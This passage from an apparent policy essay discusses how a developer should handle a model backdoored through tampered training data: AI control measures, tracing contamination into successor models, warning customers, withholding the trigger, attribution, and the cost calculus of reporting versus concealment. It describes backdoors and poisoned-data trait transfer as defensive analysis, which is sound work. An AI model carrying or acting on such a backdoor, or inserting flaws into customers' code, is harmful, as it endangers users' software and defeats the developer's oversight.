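Meanwhile, the developer can return customers to an older model that it still trusts. If too many customers depend on the current model, the developer can temporarily use AI control instead. Banerjee and Aarne list restricting a model to narrow tasks, isolating it from other systems, and monitoring its actions and written reasoning. They consider AI control the least developed of the defences they describe. It is better suited to a model that sorts documents than to one that writes software for thousands of companies. In the contractor's case, the developer should at least stop the model from working on the targeted company's code.

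The tampering may also have spread to other models. If the developer used the June model to write practice problems or to grade a successor's answers, that successor is suspect too. Reading the practice problems may not reveal the tampering, because in research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, models passed on traits through data that looked harmless. The developer should list every model that learned from the suspect one, test each, and retrain the most important ones without the suspect model's data if it cannot clear them. The list will omit any models that other companies trained on the suspect model's answers without telling the developer.

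### Warning users

The targeted company needs the first warning, since its software may already contain the flaws. Other customers need to know which version was affected, between which dates, and what to look for. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined attack on a coding agent, even after the developer finds the problem, nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so companies and the government have to rewrite years of software. A notice that identified the affected code precisely would spare customers much of that work, but the developer can write one only if it recorded which version served which customer.

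Publishing a backdoor's trigger while the model is still in use would let anyone set it off. The developer should therefore withdraw the model first, or tell affected customers privately. It should inform the authorities at the same time, even if the law does not require a report, because they may know of similar cases elsewhere.

### Attribution, and what to publish

Attribution has several stages, and the evidence gets weaker at each one. Signed records may show which account altered the data. Investigators then have to establish who was using it, whether that person meant harm, and whether anyone paid or threatened them. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's files and of economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence of a link to the Chinese government. Repairing the model should not wait for such answers, since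 a backdoor is equally dangerous whoever ordered it.

Companies and governments can both have reasons to blame a foreign state too soon. A developer looks less careless if its attacker was an intelligence service, and a government may welcome an accusation against a rival. A mistaken accusation could provoke retaliation and make life harder for innocent employees from that country. But if officials never name the state responsible, it faces no consequences, and other developers do not know whom to guard against.

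In a public notice, the developer can state at once that tampering occurred, which versions it affected and what customers should do, while withholding the trigger, the detection methods and any intelligence sources. If the developer names a suspected state, it should say how confident investigators are and whether anyone independent has seen the evidence. METR's arrangement with Anthropic offers a model for independent review, because an outsider who has read the secret material can say whether it supports the conclusion and how much the redactions conceal.

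### Should a deceived developer pay?

A developer should not face a penalty merely because somebody deceived it. It may deserve one if it let a single contractor edit data without review, ignored an employee's warning or kept selling the model after learning of the sabotage. Whether it should compensate the targeted company is a separate question, because that company did nothing wrong either and the developer was in a far better position to prevent the damage or insure against it.

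Penalties also affect whether developers report tampering. Suppose only the developer knows about it. Reporting it will cost *R* in lost business, investigations and fines. If the developer keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that the tampering is discovered anyway, at a larger cost *C*. On money alone, reporting is cheaper only if *R* is less than *q* × *C*. If reporting costs $20 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, a developer caught concealing the tampering would have to lose more than $200 million for reporting to be cheaper.

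California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation falls far short of the $200 million needed, unless there are many violations. The European maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would reach that amount for a company with annual turnover above about $6.7 billion. A regulator could instead reduce the developer's loss from reporting, *R*, by waiving fines for prompt and complete reports, or raise the chance of exposure, *q*, by protecting whistleblowers and admitting outside evaluators. If *q* rose to 50 per cent, concealment would need to cost the developer only $40 million.

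Developers will also judge the risk from how authorities treat other incidents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what Attorney General Rob Bonta described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including the attack on Hugging Face (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Although the case does not concern tampering, other companies may disclose less if disclosing an incident appears to invite a lawsuit. They also have less reason to prevent incidents if nothing ever follows one.

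A waiver for prompt reporting should protect the company but not the people responsible for the tampering. Otherwise an executive could order a secret change and, if an employee noticed it, escape punishment by having the company report it first.
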